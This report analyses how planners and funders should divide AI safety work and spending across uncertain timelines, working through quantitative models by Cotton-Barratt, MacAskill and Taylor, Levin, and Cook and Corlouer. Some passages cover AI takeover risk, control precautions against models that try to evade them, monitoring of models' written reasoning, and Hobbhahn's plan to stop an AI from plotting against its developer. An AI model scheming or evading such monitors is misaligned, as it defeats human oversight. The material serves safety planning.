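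Evidence for late arrival, by contrast, builds up mostly as years pass without transformative AI. Suppose the 30 percent chance of early arrival is spread evenly over the next three years. After one year without transformative AI, the chance of early arrival falls to 20/90, or 22 percent. After two years it falls to 10/80, or 12.5 percent, which is low enough to make the late plan the best of the three. A planner can count on this evidence but can't get it any sooner.

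Ord's claim therefore holds up fairly well for planning purposes. There will be warnings, and a planner should watch for them, but they will probably be disputed and leave too little time for preparations that take a long time.

### Is it easier to switch from early work to late work?

A popular argument in AI safety is that planners should prepare for early arrival first. If AI doesn't arrive early, they will still have years to start longer projects, whereas if they start with the longer projects and AI does arrive early, they will have no time to switch.

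The effect on the foundation's choice can be large. Suppose the foundation can convert the early plan into something like the late plan once it becomes clear that AI isn't arriving soon, so that the early plan scores 85 in a late arrival instead of 70. Its regret there falls from 20 to 5. The early plan then beats the late plan if the probability of early arrival is above 5/65, or about 8 percent, instead of 25 percent.

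The argument fails for work that has to be done in sequence over many years, especially when the work compounds. If a research field doubles in size every four years, starting it three years late leaves it about 40 percent smaller at every later date than it would have been, and extra money in 2040 won't easily make up the difference. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income. He and Will MacAskill founded it in 2009, and it took 17 years to pass 10,000 members.

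Delay does less harm to long projects whose benefits don't compound. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2030 instead of 2027 finishes in 2035 instead of 2032. If transformative AI arrives in 2046, they get eleven working years after graduating instead of fourteen, which is a real but bearable loss. "Long-term work" is too broad a category for this decision, because a planner can postpone many doctorates more safely than the founding of a field.

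The argument creates a further problem if the planner repeats it every year. Suppose the chance of AI arriving within the next few years stays at 30 percent, because each year without it brings new evidence that it is close. If the foundation can choose only between the early and late plans, it will pick the early plan each time, and after ten years it will still not have started the long-term work. Something like this happened to Ord. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AGI might be too close, but he turned out to have plenty of time. After it came out, he thought it was too late for another book, and he now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

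Switching is easier in one direction than the other, which is a good reason for the foundation to put most of its flexible money into early work. But it should make an exception for the few projects that grow by compounding, and start those now on a small scale.

### Paying to keep an option open

Keeping an option open usually takes money or work, though people often say they are doing it when they are only putting off a decision. For example, a government that may need to inspect AI data centres in 2028 has to train inspectors before then. Otherwise it won't be able to inspect them, however carefully it has followed the news.

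In the running example, suppose that waiting a year for the 80 percent signal without preparing would add 20 points of regret if AI came early. The expected regret is then 6.4 + 0.3 × 20 = 12.4, so the foundation would do better to adopt the mixed plan at once, with an expected regret of 10.1. Now suppose it can use the year to prepare to start the early plan quickly, for example by hiring a few people and building basic versions of its safeguards. If these preparations add 2 points of regret in either future and reduce the loss from waiting to 3, the expected regret is 6.4 + 2 + 0.9 = 9.3, which is lower than either alternative. If the preparations add more than 2.8 points, the foundation should adopt the mixed plan without waiting for the signal.

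| What the foundation does at 30 percent | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Adopts the mixed plan now | 10.1 |
| Waits a year without preparing | 12.4 |
| Waits a year and pays to stay ready | 9.3 |

Sometimes the mixed plan itself keeps options open. The foundation can start with the mixed plan and move the money when the evidence comes in if it makes one-year grants, but not if it makes ten-year grants.

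An option is useful only if the planner can finish the work between the warning and the event. If the warning comes a year ahead, a safeguard that takes three years will be ready in time only if someone has already done two years of the work. The most valuable preparation is therefore whatever takes longest and can't be hurried, such as training specialists or getting permission to see a company's internal data. Spending that is needed only at the end can usually wait. Legislators can do the same by passing a law whose requirements take effect only when an agreed event occurs.

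People disagree about whether using some options early uses them up. One commenter on Elmore's essay cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who worries that campaigning for a pause too soon could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. On this view, campaigners should save their political influence until AI is improving extremely fast. Elmore thinks influence grows with use, and that a dramatic incident will increase support for a pause only if people already know the idea. Another commenter supported her by citing a finding that US presidents who win votes in Congress tend to find later votes easier. But that finding is about presidents who win, and a pause campaign might fail for years. The case for speaking early therefore rests mostly on Elmore's other point, that ideas take time to spread.

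Someone also has to notice when to use the option. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If the warning period lasts only a year, a delay that long uses up almost a third of it.

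## Weighing each scenario by how much difference one's work would make

In the running example, wrongly choosing the late plan does three times as much damage as wrongly choosing the early one. Most of the foundation's decisions followed from that ratio, but the example assumed it. A real planner has to estimate how much difference the same effort would make if AI arrived early and if it arrived late. People who work on AI safety call this "leverage".

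A scenario's weight in the decision is its probability times how much difference the planner's work would make in it. Suppose early arrival has a 30 percent chance, and a year of work aimed at the scenario that occurs does three times as much good if AI comes early as if it comes late. The weights are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for early arrival and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for late arrival. Planning for early arrival is therefore the better choice, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

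It stops being better when the chance of early arrival falls below 25 percent, which is also the foundation's threshold probability. The two calculations agree because the regrets of 60 and 20 already measure leverage. Multiplying the regrets by a leverage factor as well would count leverage twice.

Leverage, like regret, excludes harm that no plan could prevent, so a future gets no weight if it would end in disaster whatever the foundation did.

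### Why neglected scenarios get extra weight

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's contribution counts for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared a little extra safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with the same amount aimed at AI arriving "later", in the following five decades.

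The value of an extra unit of work is the probability $p$ that people will face the problem, times the chance that the extra unit solves it. That chance depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Suppose solving it could take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Every tenfold increase in total effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. If the world will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before AI arrives, another 100 add about 1 percentage point, but if it will do 10,000, another 100 add only about 0.1.

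The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort $r$. The slope of a logarithm is $1/r$, so when total effort is ten times as large, each extra unit raises that chance by a tenth as much.

Cotton-Barratt also included a factor $n$ for nearsightedness. People working long before AI arrives have to guess what it will look like, so some of their work will miss the point. The factor measures how relevant a unit of work done today will turn out to be. With $S$ for soon and $L$ for later, the relative value of the two kinds of work is

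$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate each ratio. Eight answered the probability question after a discussion, and five answered each of the other questions without discussion. The table also includes $h$, the work already done on each problem, which his other model uses.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range |
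|---|---|---|---|
| $p(S)/p(L)$ | Probability of soon against later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| $n(S)/n(L)$ | Relevance of today's work | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| $r(L)/r(S)$ | Total work before AI arrives, later against soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| $h(L)/h(S)$ | Work done so far, later against soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on the soon problem was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though his colleagues thought the later problem was more than four times as likely to be the real one.

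### When work attracts more work

That calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't think this was accurate, so he also modelled the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work draws in new people. In that model, adding 1 percent to the work done so far makes the total 1 percent higher at every later date.

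With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 10,000. The soon problem therefore loses the advantage it had from its smaller total. What matters is how large the extra unit is compared with the work done so far, so a unit added to a problem with little history counts for more:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)} = 0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$$

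Work on the later problem is now worth about one and a half times as much, which reverses the conclusion. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people working on the later problem should mostly try to attract others to it. He also thought the results weakly favoured doing more to prepare for early arrival.

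"Weakly" is right, because the inputs are guesses by eight or fewer colleagues. The first calculation gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to every question and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could change a definite preference for soon into a definite one for later.

The result also depends on assuming that returns to effort are logarithmic. The earlier example of splitting a budget assumed instead that a programme had to spend four times as much to achieve twice as much. Under that assumption, ten times as much total effort makes an extra unit of effort worth about a third as much, rather than a tenth. The first calculation then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, so the soon problem loses its threefold advantage.

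Some of the guesses are also dated. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided early scenarios because they would be embarrassed to have spent twenty years on something that never happened. Ord now suspects that people who work on AI risk focus too much on early scenarios. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 30 percent, a probability ratio of 0.43. If three times as much past work had gone to late arrival, as the institute's researchers thought, the growth model would now slightly favour early work, by 1.3 to one. If three times as much had gone to early arrival, it would favour late work by seven to one. A rough count of how many people are preparing for each scenario would therefore be useful, and Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests making one.

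### What a future without takeover would be worth

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if a good future would follow. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor build on this point in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published in January. Let $s$ be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, and $v$ the value of the future if nobody loses control in that way. If a future after takeover counts as zero, the expected value of the future is $s \times v$, and a small improvement in either factor changes it by about

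$$v\,\Delta s + s\,\Delta v$$

The first term is the benefit of reducing the risk of AI takeover, and the second is the benefit of improving a future without takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. People working on takeover risk therefore need to consider how good the future would be without a takeover, and people working to prevent coups need to consider how likely AI takeover is to make their work irrelevant.

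MacAskill and Taylor compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each of them estimated $v$ by multiplying four probabilities:

- **Power.** No group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all of the world's resources.
- **Catastrophe.** The world avoids other disasters, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic.
- **Values.** Enough of the people with influence have values that would lead somewhere good after careful thought.
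- **Reflection.** Society does that thinking without locking in its views too soon, and people with different values manage to strike deals.

| Value of the future without takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's figures are much lower, mainly because he puts the chance of good enough values in the 2027 world at 16 percent, while Taylor puts it at 57 percent. This disagreement hardly affects the choice of timeline, which depends only on the ratios between dates. Both rate 2035 highest, at 1.29 times the 2027 figure for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. So someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would make more difference in the 2027 world only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's numbers, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

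The value is lower in 2027 mostly because a sudden leap in AI would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and lower in 2045 mostly because China is more likely to be ahead by then. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States wins the race at 95 percent in the 2027 world, 80 percent in 2035 and 50 percent in 2045, and he thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership. A reader who rejects that political judgement loses the main reason for thinking 2045 would be worse than 2035. Taylor's figure for 2045 also seems to be slightly wrong, since her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Correcting it would reduce 2035's advantage over 2045 from the published 1.93 to about 1.75.

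Neither author trusts the numbers much. Both had expected the future to look better on longer timelines, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They consider the concept more important than the figures. Still, the estimates suggest that adjusting for the value of the future changes the weights only modestly, since a factor of 1.5 is small beside the tenfold difference in total effort that the institute's researchers guessed at in 2015.

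### Why researchers and funders get different advice

MacAskill and Taylor advise well-informed researchers and policymakers to focus on short timelines if they can start work on takeover risk immediately. They advise funders who want to reduce the same risk to focus on dates closer to 2035. If little time is left, they think the work will lack skilled people rather than money, because new projects couldn't absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. With more time, funders could build up organisations and might eventually be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers.

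The effective altruism community, which includes many of the people concerned about AI risk, has grown by roughly 10 to 25 percent a year, according to MacAskill and Taylor. If safety work as a whole grew at that rate from 2027 to 2035, the total would rise by a factor of between 2.1 and 6. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithm, a researcher's work next year would then be 2.1 to 6 times as effective against takeover in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world, more than enough to outweigh a factor of 1.54. But a funder can invest the money and spend it later. If the investment grows as fast as the field, the funder's share of the total stays the same, and so does its effect on the risk. The higher value of the 2035 future then makes waiting the better choice. If governments join in and the field grows faster than the funder's investments, this reason to wait gets weaker.

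The choice also depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk three times as much in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world. On MacAskill's estimates, their leverage would be about twice as high in 2027 (3/1.54 ≈ 1.95). They should work on the 2027 scenario if they think it is at least about half as likely as the 2035 one.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who want to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover plan for longer timelines, such as 2045. They think the chance of avoiding takeover rises when society has more time to prepare. If, to use invented figures, that chance were 60 percent in 2027 and 80 percent in 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2045. They don't know whether later improvements would be larger or smaller. People would understand the problems better by then, but today's safety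 community would probably have less influence over the leading AI projects, especially if governments ran them or China led.

People usually give long timelines more weight because they expect resources and understanding to grow. That growth is a good reason to think a community can achieve more in total if AI comes late, but it gives a researcher much less guidance about what to do this year. If people in 2034 will understand the problem far better, they can do most of the work on a 2035 arrival themselves, which makes today's attempt at it worth less. An estimate of what later effort could achieve is useful for deciding how much to save, but choosing next year's project requires an estimate of what that one year of work would add.

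### When the important decisions will happen

So far, this report has treated AI's arrival as a deadline. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026) objects that the most important decisions about AI will be spread over the years before and after any milestone, and that some have probably been made already. Levin, who writes for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, proposes planning around a distribution of "decision importance, adjusted for leverage", or DIAL.

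Levin's figures for importance come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher with fairly short timelines. Greenblatt endorsed putting 15 percent of the importance before 2029 and 40 percent after 2036. Levin then multiplied each share by an estimate of leverage and rescaled the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Period | Share of importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
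|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from least important to most important. To show how this affects a decision, Levin considers someone who could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into a policy job. He assumes the degree would make them 40 percent more effective in each working year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

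If they plan only for transformative AI arriving at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good. Without the degree they work for seven years before then, and with it they work for five years that count as 1.4 each, which is also seven.

The degree gains 0.4 of a working year for each year that AI arrives after 2033, up to a limit of 1.2, because its benefit ends in 2036. It loses 0.4 for each year that AI arrives before 2033, up to two full years if AI arrives at the end of 2028. Over the whole distribution of arrival dates that Levin used, the degree is only barely the better choice.

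With the periods weighted by decision importance instead of arrival dates, going straight to work covers the first three, which total 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Getting the degree first means missing the first period but makes work in the next two 40 percent more valuable, for a score of 1.4 × 45 = 63, which is again higher. Adjusting for leverage raises the first period from 15 to 45, so going straight to work scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. Levin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive at once with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

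The multiplier of 3 clearly drives this reversal. Levin took his multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and he says they may be completely wrong. But skipping the degree is the better choice whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times as much leverage as work in the next eight years:

| Leverage before 2029 | Straight to work | Degree first |
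|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 63 |
| 1.2 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 75 | 63 |
| 3 | 90 | 63 |

The survey could therefore be wrong by a factor of two without changing the answer. Dividing the 3 by MacAskill's 1.54, to allow for a less valuable future on short timelines, still leaves about 1.9. The multiplier of one third for the years after 2036 doesn't change the choice, because the degree has no effect by then.

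The result is more sensitive to the other inputs. Without any adjustment for leverage, the degree is no longer the better choice if it makes the person less than 33 percent more effective, or if the share of importance before 2029 rises above 18 percent, with the extra taken from the years after 2036. Levin published his proposal in June, five months before METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. If that estimate persuaded someone to move more than three percentage points of importance into the next two years, skipping the degree is the better choice for them even if they think leverage is the same in every period. With a full leverage multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worth the wait.

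Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree. He also isn't sure that the AI safety field is far from the division of effort that his adjusted shares imply.

### Optimists, pessimists and the shape of success

Levin gives two of Greenblatt's reasons for expecting work to have more leverage on short timelines. First, the problem is more neglected on short timelines, because world leaders and many others will probably turn to it if there is time. Second, short timelines are more predictable. If AI arrives within a few years, people already know roughly which companies will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office.

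Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are riskier, so there is more risk for good work to remove. Delaney explains that someone who considers disaster unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to come from unusually fast arrivals, which leave society little time to respond. He then gives an argument for the opposite conclusion, that someone who thinks disaster almost certain on short timelines should work on the longer ones, where success is still possible. People in the field call this "playing to your outs", after card players who assume they will draw the card they need because they lose otherwise.

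Both arguments follow from assuming that the chance of success rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. Extra effort then achieves little when either failure or success is nearly certain, and most in between. A small increase in effort raises the chance of success $s$ by an amount proportional to $s(1-s)$.

| | Chance of success, short timeline | Chance of success, longer timeline | Effect of the same push, short against longer |
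|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 95% | 3.4 times as large |
| Pessimist | 10% | 50% | 0.36 times as large |

The probabilities here are invented, but they show why two people with the same timeline forecast can reasonably focus their work on different timelines. The greater risk in short timelines is a reason to focus on them only for someone who thinks the chances of success there are fairly good.

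How neglected each timeline is can still change the pessimist's answer. If each doubling of total effort moves the world the same distance along the curve, the value of a unit of work is also inversely proportional to the total, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The pessimist in the table should then favour the longer timeline only if it will receive less than 2.8 times as much total effort. Someone who gives the short timeline just a 1 percent chance of success should favour the longer one unless it will receive more than 25 times as much. Playing to one's outs is therefore a strong argument only for people who are close to certain of failure on short timelines and who trust that judgement, although nobody knows how hard the problem is.

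### How a whole community should divide its effort

Neglect is a reason for one more person to join, and it gets weaker with each person who does. The model with logarithmic returns also gives the best division for everyone together. Let $B$ be the effort available before the period of early arrival ends and $F$ the later effort, which exists only if AI comes late. If $p$ is the chance of early arrival, the best share of present effort to spend on it is

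$$x = p\left(1 + \frac{F}{B}\right)$$

up to a maximum of 100 percent. The community in effect divides all its effort, present and future, in proportion to the probabilities. Since later effort can help only with a late arrival, present effort has to supply the whole of the early share.

If the chance of early arrival is 30 percent and later effort will equal present effort, the community should spend 60 percent of its present effort preparing for early arrival. At the same probability, it should spend all of its present effort on early arrival if later effort will be more than 2.3 times as large. That is a low threshold. If the early period lasts three years and the late period lasts nine, and the field grows by 10 percent a year, later effort will be about 5.5 times present effort.

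A community that took this literally would do nothing to prepare for late arrival until the early period had passed. The formula assumes that people can make up any neglected work on late arrival afterwards, unit for unit, which isn't true of projects that grow by compounding. Cotton-Barratt's growth model suits those projects better. The weight neglect deserves therefore depends largely on whether someone could do the same work just as well in five years.

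Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, which would be around 2033 for Ord's distribution. Under the quantile rule for choosing a date to be ready by, a planner would choose the 30th percentile if each year of being late were 2.3 times as bad as each year of being early. This is a milder preference for early dates than the foundation's ratio of three to one.

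Individuals don't have to follow the average, though. Delaney thinks that people inside leading AI companies and in important government posts should plan for very short timelines, and that secondary-school students should plan for longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. Many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years, so they have more leverage if AI comes late. Delaney expects work on US government policy to matter on nearly all timelines, and policy work in China and in middle-sized powers to matter more on medium and long ones. One reader asked him to extend this into a table with a rough leverage estimate for each kind of work on each timeline. The table would show which work is valuable whenever AI arrives, and where a community is doing too little.

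## Choosing safety research and pacing its funding

Safety research projects differ greatly in how long they take. A test of a current model can be useful within weeks, while a new theory of what makes an AI trustworthy may take more than a decade. To match a project to a timeline, planners need to know when it will produce something usable, and whether more people could speed it up or each step has to wait for the one before. They also need to know how much of the result will still matter if AI arrives earlier or later than expected.

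| Kind of research | First usable results | Can more people speed it up? | Value if AI comes early | Value if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations: testing what models can do and how they behave | Weeks to months | Yes | High | Single tests go out of date, but methods and skilled testers remain |
| Monitoring the reasoning that models write out | Months | Yes | High | Low, if models stop reasoning in readable text |
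| Control: precautions meant to work even if a model tries to evade them | Months to a few years | Mostly | High | Medium, since stronger models need new precautions |
| Security against theft of models | Months for the basics, years for the best | Partly | Only what is finished | High |
| Interpretability: finding out what happens inside a model | Months for simple detectors, years for a full account | Partly | Mostly the simple detectors | High, if it carries over to new designs |
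| Foundational theory | Many years | Hardly | Low, unless AI can finish it | High, if the theory is right |
| Field-building | A year or more | Partly, since each generation trains the next | Only people already trained | High, because it compounds |

These entries are rough judgements. Nobody has measured how well each kind of research keeps its value.

### A research plan for AI in 2027

Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He also assumed that nobody would make a scientific breakthrough in time, so the plan had to rely on improved versions of existing tools.

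He wanted the company, at a minimum, to protect its models from theft and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research (the effort to make AI do what its developers intend) isn't successfully plotting against the company. His top priorities were therefore monitoring, control, evaluations, security, research on deception, and keeping models' written reasoning readable.

Hobbhahn put interpretability in a second layer. He wrote that working out the fundamentals first is "too risky of a bet" if time is short. He still wanted people to continue that research and to try existing techniques on real problems, since a developer could run thousands of simple detectors inside a current model at almost no extra cost. He also wondered whether researchers should mostly write project proposals, perhaps a hundred of them, for AI to carry out later. That would make sense if AI becomes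 good at carrying out research before it becomes good at choosing it, and METR's November tests suggest that it will.

Security work takes a long time to produce benefits, but a plan for short timelines still needs it. Hobbhahn thought a company probably couldn't reach the highest level of protection within two or three years, so it would have to choose which measures to start first. In the discussion of *What's the short timeline plan?*, a reader replied that the next level down would not stop the most capable governments from stealing a model if they made the theft a top priority.

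Other readers thought the plan left out too much. One said it assumed governments would not react in time, and so omitted work such as showing officials what dangerous models can do and preparing for emergencies. Another wanted more on alignment itself, because control only works until it fails. A third objected to Hobbhahn's claim that a plan without all of his top priorities would very likely end in catastrophe, arguing that readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough for the first such AI, even without a second line of defence. Hobbhahn conceded this and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

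Anyone sorting research should consider how much AI will soon speed up each kind, a question raised in one reply. Work limited by labour, such as writing evaluations, could become much faster, but work limited by computing power would gain less. A planner loses little by postponing labour-limited work if nobody needs the results in the meantime.

### Does work for early arrival keep its value?

Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines is generally still useful, and does little harm, if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well in practice. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which is known for its work on control, so he knows this kind of research well and also has a stake in it.

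There is good reason to expect the difference he describes. A finished safeguard loses value only as it ages if AI arrives later than expected, but an unfinished theory may be worth nothing if AI arrives sooner.

Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, between 1 and 30 percent of the research on 2022's language models will still be useful then. If the research loses value at a steady rate, about 19 to 65 percent of its value would remain after ten years.

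That range makes a large difference to the foundation's choice. If AI arrives late, its early plan scores 70 and its late plan scores 90. If the early plan achieved only 19 percent of the late plan's score, it would score about 17 and its regret would be about 73. The foundation would then need a 55 percent chance of early arrival to choose the early plan, instead of 25 percent. At 65 percent of the late plan's score, it would need a 34 percent chance. Much of the case for preparing early therefore depends on Greenblatt being right about transfer.

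He is probably right about security, evaluation methods and the skills people learn on the job, but the case for monitoring is weaker. One of Hobbhahn's readers predicted that models that reason in internal numbers will eventually do better than models that reason in words. If so, tools for reading the words will lose most of their value. Influence over AI companies loses its value fastest. Cook and Corlouer assumed that half of it disappears in less than three years, as staff move on and other companies take the lead, which would leave about 8 percent after ten years.

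Some work that prepares for AI arriving late is also useful if it arrives early. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that MATS, a training programme, takes about 100 people a year and that over 80 percent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Its recent graduates can contribute before 2030, and they can train others if AI takes longer. A new university department would be much less useful if AI arrives early.

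Someone could test Greenblatt's claim by taking the safety research of, say, 2018 and checking how much of it people still use. Without that check, funders are relying on the opinions of people who do or fund the work. If AI arrives late, even research that keeps most of its value can be the wrong choice when it took the place of work whose value would have compounded.

### A model of how fast to spend

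A funder has to decide how much to spend each year as well as what to spend it on. Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year, the funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI development, and invests the rest. The user supplies about 40 inputs, of which these matter most:

- **Timelines.** The user gives two points, such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and 75 percent by 2060, and the program fits a curve to them.
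- **Returns on capital.** Cook and Corlouer started with \$4 billion growing at 20 percent a year, with growth falling towards 8.5 percent over the next decade.
- **Diminishing returns.** Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research that year. For influence, the gain is 15 percent.
- **Growth of influence.** People who already have influence gain more of it at a lower cost, but it fades. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for it, eventually costing 50 times its 2015 price.
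- **Difficulty.** The user estimates the chance that AGI would go well if it arrived this year, and how steeply more preparation would raise that chance.

The program then looks for the spending schedule that gives the highest value of

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,Q(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the chance that it goes well given the research and influence built up by then. $Q$ follows an S-shaped curve. The discount rate $d$, set at 2 percent a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. So $U$ is roughly the overall chance of success.

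The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year, were approximately these:

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent. Compared with spending a steady 4 percent, the best schedules raised the chance of success by 2 to 39 percent in relative terms.

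Diminishing returns explain much of this. With these inputs, spreading a sum evenly over five years produces about three times as much research as spending it all in one. If the funder instead waits five years while its capital grows by 20 percent a year, it has 2.5 times as much money, but spending all of it in one year produces only 31 percent more research than spending the original sum in one year. Saving for a final burst therefore produces much less research than spending steadily.

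If safety is hard and AGI is close, a funder has to spend fast to have any real chance, but if AGI is far away, the funder does better to let its capital grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. For the same reason, a funder with ten times as much money should spend at a higher rate, and one with a tenth as much should save more.

Whether research has to happen in sequence mattered less than one might expect. The best spending rate went up both when earlier work opened up many problems that people could tackle side by side and when progress came to depend on a few problems that only a few people could solve. Cook and Corlouer had no explanation for the second result.

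They also considered a "fire alarm", a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend a tenth of the money in the last six months raised the chance of success by 36 percent, again in relative terms. But the funder should still spend faster beforehand. Doubling the money spent on research during the alarm would produce only about 4 percent more research, because by then only a few people inside the leading company could do useful work.

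The 35 percent figure rests on very little, since Cook spent "at least five minutes" on each input, "sometimes no more". When Cook allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs at once, the best fixed rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent a year, or, if the rate could change in 2030, about 8 percent until then and 6 percent afterwards. This supports the milder conclusion that funders in 2022 were spending too slowly, perhaps at half the best rate.

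The model also leaves out research funded by anyone else, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. More than half of the money they estimated effective altruism had was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published.

### What funders spend now

Spending has since grown greatly. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy in 2022), committed \$168 million in 2024 and \$351 million in 2025 and is on track to commit more than \$1 billion in 2026, according to its head of AI safety grants in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders whose total should rise from roughly \$550 million in 2025 to about \$1.8 billion this year, though it counts some of the money twice.

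Nobody knows how much capital is available for AI safety, so nobody can say what share of it this year's spending of \$1.8 billion represents. The share is 5 percent if the total is \$36 billion and about 35 percent if it is \$5 billion. The founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly \$80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at \$79 billion in October, before the company went public. The pledge is voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't said who will receive the money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, moved an Anthropic stake now worth billions into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). If half of the founders' pledge goes to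 AI safety, this year's spending is below 5 percent of the money that may be available.

Coefficient Giving expects a large increase in funding and treats it as a reason to spend more now. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Spending now helps the field grow, and a larger field will be able to use later donations well. Coefficient Giving's AI timelines have also shortened, but it thinks most of its work would be worth doing on long timelines too.

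The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns shares in OpenAI worth over \$150 billion and plans to give away at least \$1 billion, or about 0.7 percent of that, in the coming year. *USD1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the foundation should give away \$25 billion within two years. The post reasons that if OpenAI keeps growing, the foundation will have more money than it can spend well, and that if OpenAI builds an AI that transforms the world, the foundation's donations will stop mattering. A commenter objected that many recipients would rather have \$10,000 in six years than \$100 today. This objection is weak for safety research because, under Cook and Corlouer's diminishing returns, a hundred times as much money buys only about four times as much research in a year, and money given in six years does nothing for an AI that arrives in year three.

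Another commenter made a better case for patience. Giving away billions well is hard, and Coefficient Giving took until 2025 to direct more than \$1 billion in a single year. The commenter proposed a public target for the foundation, such as reaching 5 percent by 2028. (Only part of this money concerns AI safety. The bulletin expects about \$250 million from the foundation in 2026.)

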